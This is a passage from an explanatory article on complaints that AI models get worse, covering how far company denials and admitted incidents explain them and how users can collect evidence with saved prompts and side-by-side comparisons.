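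In September, days after GPT-6 Astra's release, users complained that it too had become worse. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions three popular explanations: too little computing power, deliberate limits, and a system that sent users to weaker models. Chinese-language users seemed to be the most affected. OpenAI released an update, which some users said helped but didn't fully fix the problem.

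OpenAI now sometimes announces such problems itself. On October 27 it opened a public incident called *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which began as an investigation of a "potential issue" with one of its models.

### What a denial leaves open

A company knows far more than its users about what it has changed, so its denial deserves some weight. But a company will sincerely deny a fault that its tests have missed, so the denial is weak evidence against a fault of that kind. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic at first thought the reports looked like normal variation. Its account also grew as it investigated. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the first incident, shows that it added another affected model on September 12, more than five weeks after the trouble began.

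Denials also tend to be about intentions. OpenAI said in 2023 that the laziness wasn't intentional, but it could still have been real. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 account that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet it had chosen to lower Claude Code's default effort to make answers much faster, knowing from its own tests that they would also be slightly less intelligent. The company told users about the change in the product and later called it the wrong trade-off. Anthropic's statement is true if "model" means the weights, but a user who takes it to mean whatever answers in Claude Code could reasonably disagree.

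An admitted fault doesn't explain every complaint either. When a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests, most of the users who got bad results that week got them for some other reason. Suppose a model that is working normally fails at one task in five, and each user gives it 20 tasks a week. About 3 per cent of users will see at least eight failures, twice the usual number, by chance. Among a million users, that is some 32,000 people who could sincerely report that the model has got worse.

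### Evidence a user could collect

The best protection against a faulty memory is a set of saved prompts. A user can choose some tasks with answers that are easy to check, run them several times on the first of every month, and save the results with the date, model name, product version and effort setting. Each run should start in a new conversation, because earlier messages become part of the model's input. For tasks without a clear right answer, someone who doesn't know the dates should compare the old and new replies. Testing should begin before anything seems wrong, because someone who starts after a terrible week will probably see an improvement whether or not the model changes.

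Rerunning the prompts also keeps the tasks the same. People tend to give a model harder work as they come to trust it, and may then blame the model when it fails more often.

Detecting a fall in score from 80 to 65 per cent takes about 135 runs on each date, by the formula used earlier for tips. Other signs are much quicker to spot. GPT-4's answers shrank from 638 characters to four, which anyone could have seen without a statistical test. A single Thai word in an English reply is strong evidence of a fault, because a healthy system almost never produces one. So besides the score, it is worth recording the length of each reply, how long the model took, and whether it showed its working.

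Different comparisons can also separate the possible causes.

| What the user compares | What a clear difference points to |
|---|---|
| The same dated snapshot on two dates | A fault in the servers or software that run the model |
| An older and a newer snapshot on the same day | A change in the model |
| The chat product and direct access to the same model | The product's hidden instructions, settings or bugs |
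| Two effort settings in the same product | A change in the default could explain the complaint |

The third comparison would have been the right one for Claude Code in 2026, and Chen and colleagues essentially made the second. None of these comparisons can show why a company made a change.

Users worried about GPT-6 Astra had a way to test the remaining theory, that the company was secretly giving them a weaker model. 快科技 describes a web page that supplies three random challenges. The user gives these to the chatbot and pastes its replies back into the page. Models asked for random numbers tend to produce certain patterns, and the page uses these to guess which GPT model replied. This is better than asking the chatbot for its name, because a hidden instruction can dictate the answer. But the result depends on the accuracy of the page's records of each model's patterns, and even if the model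 matches, the company could still be running it with less time to reason.

One person's records may also not show a fault that affects other people. In August 2025, a Claude user whose messages kept going to unaffected servers could have rerun the same prompts every day and found nothing wrong, while another user got repeated bad answers. Specific examples sent in by users helped Anthropic find the faults. OpenAI's Codex team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it.
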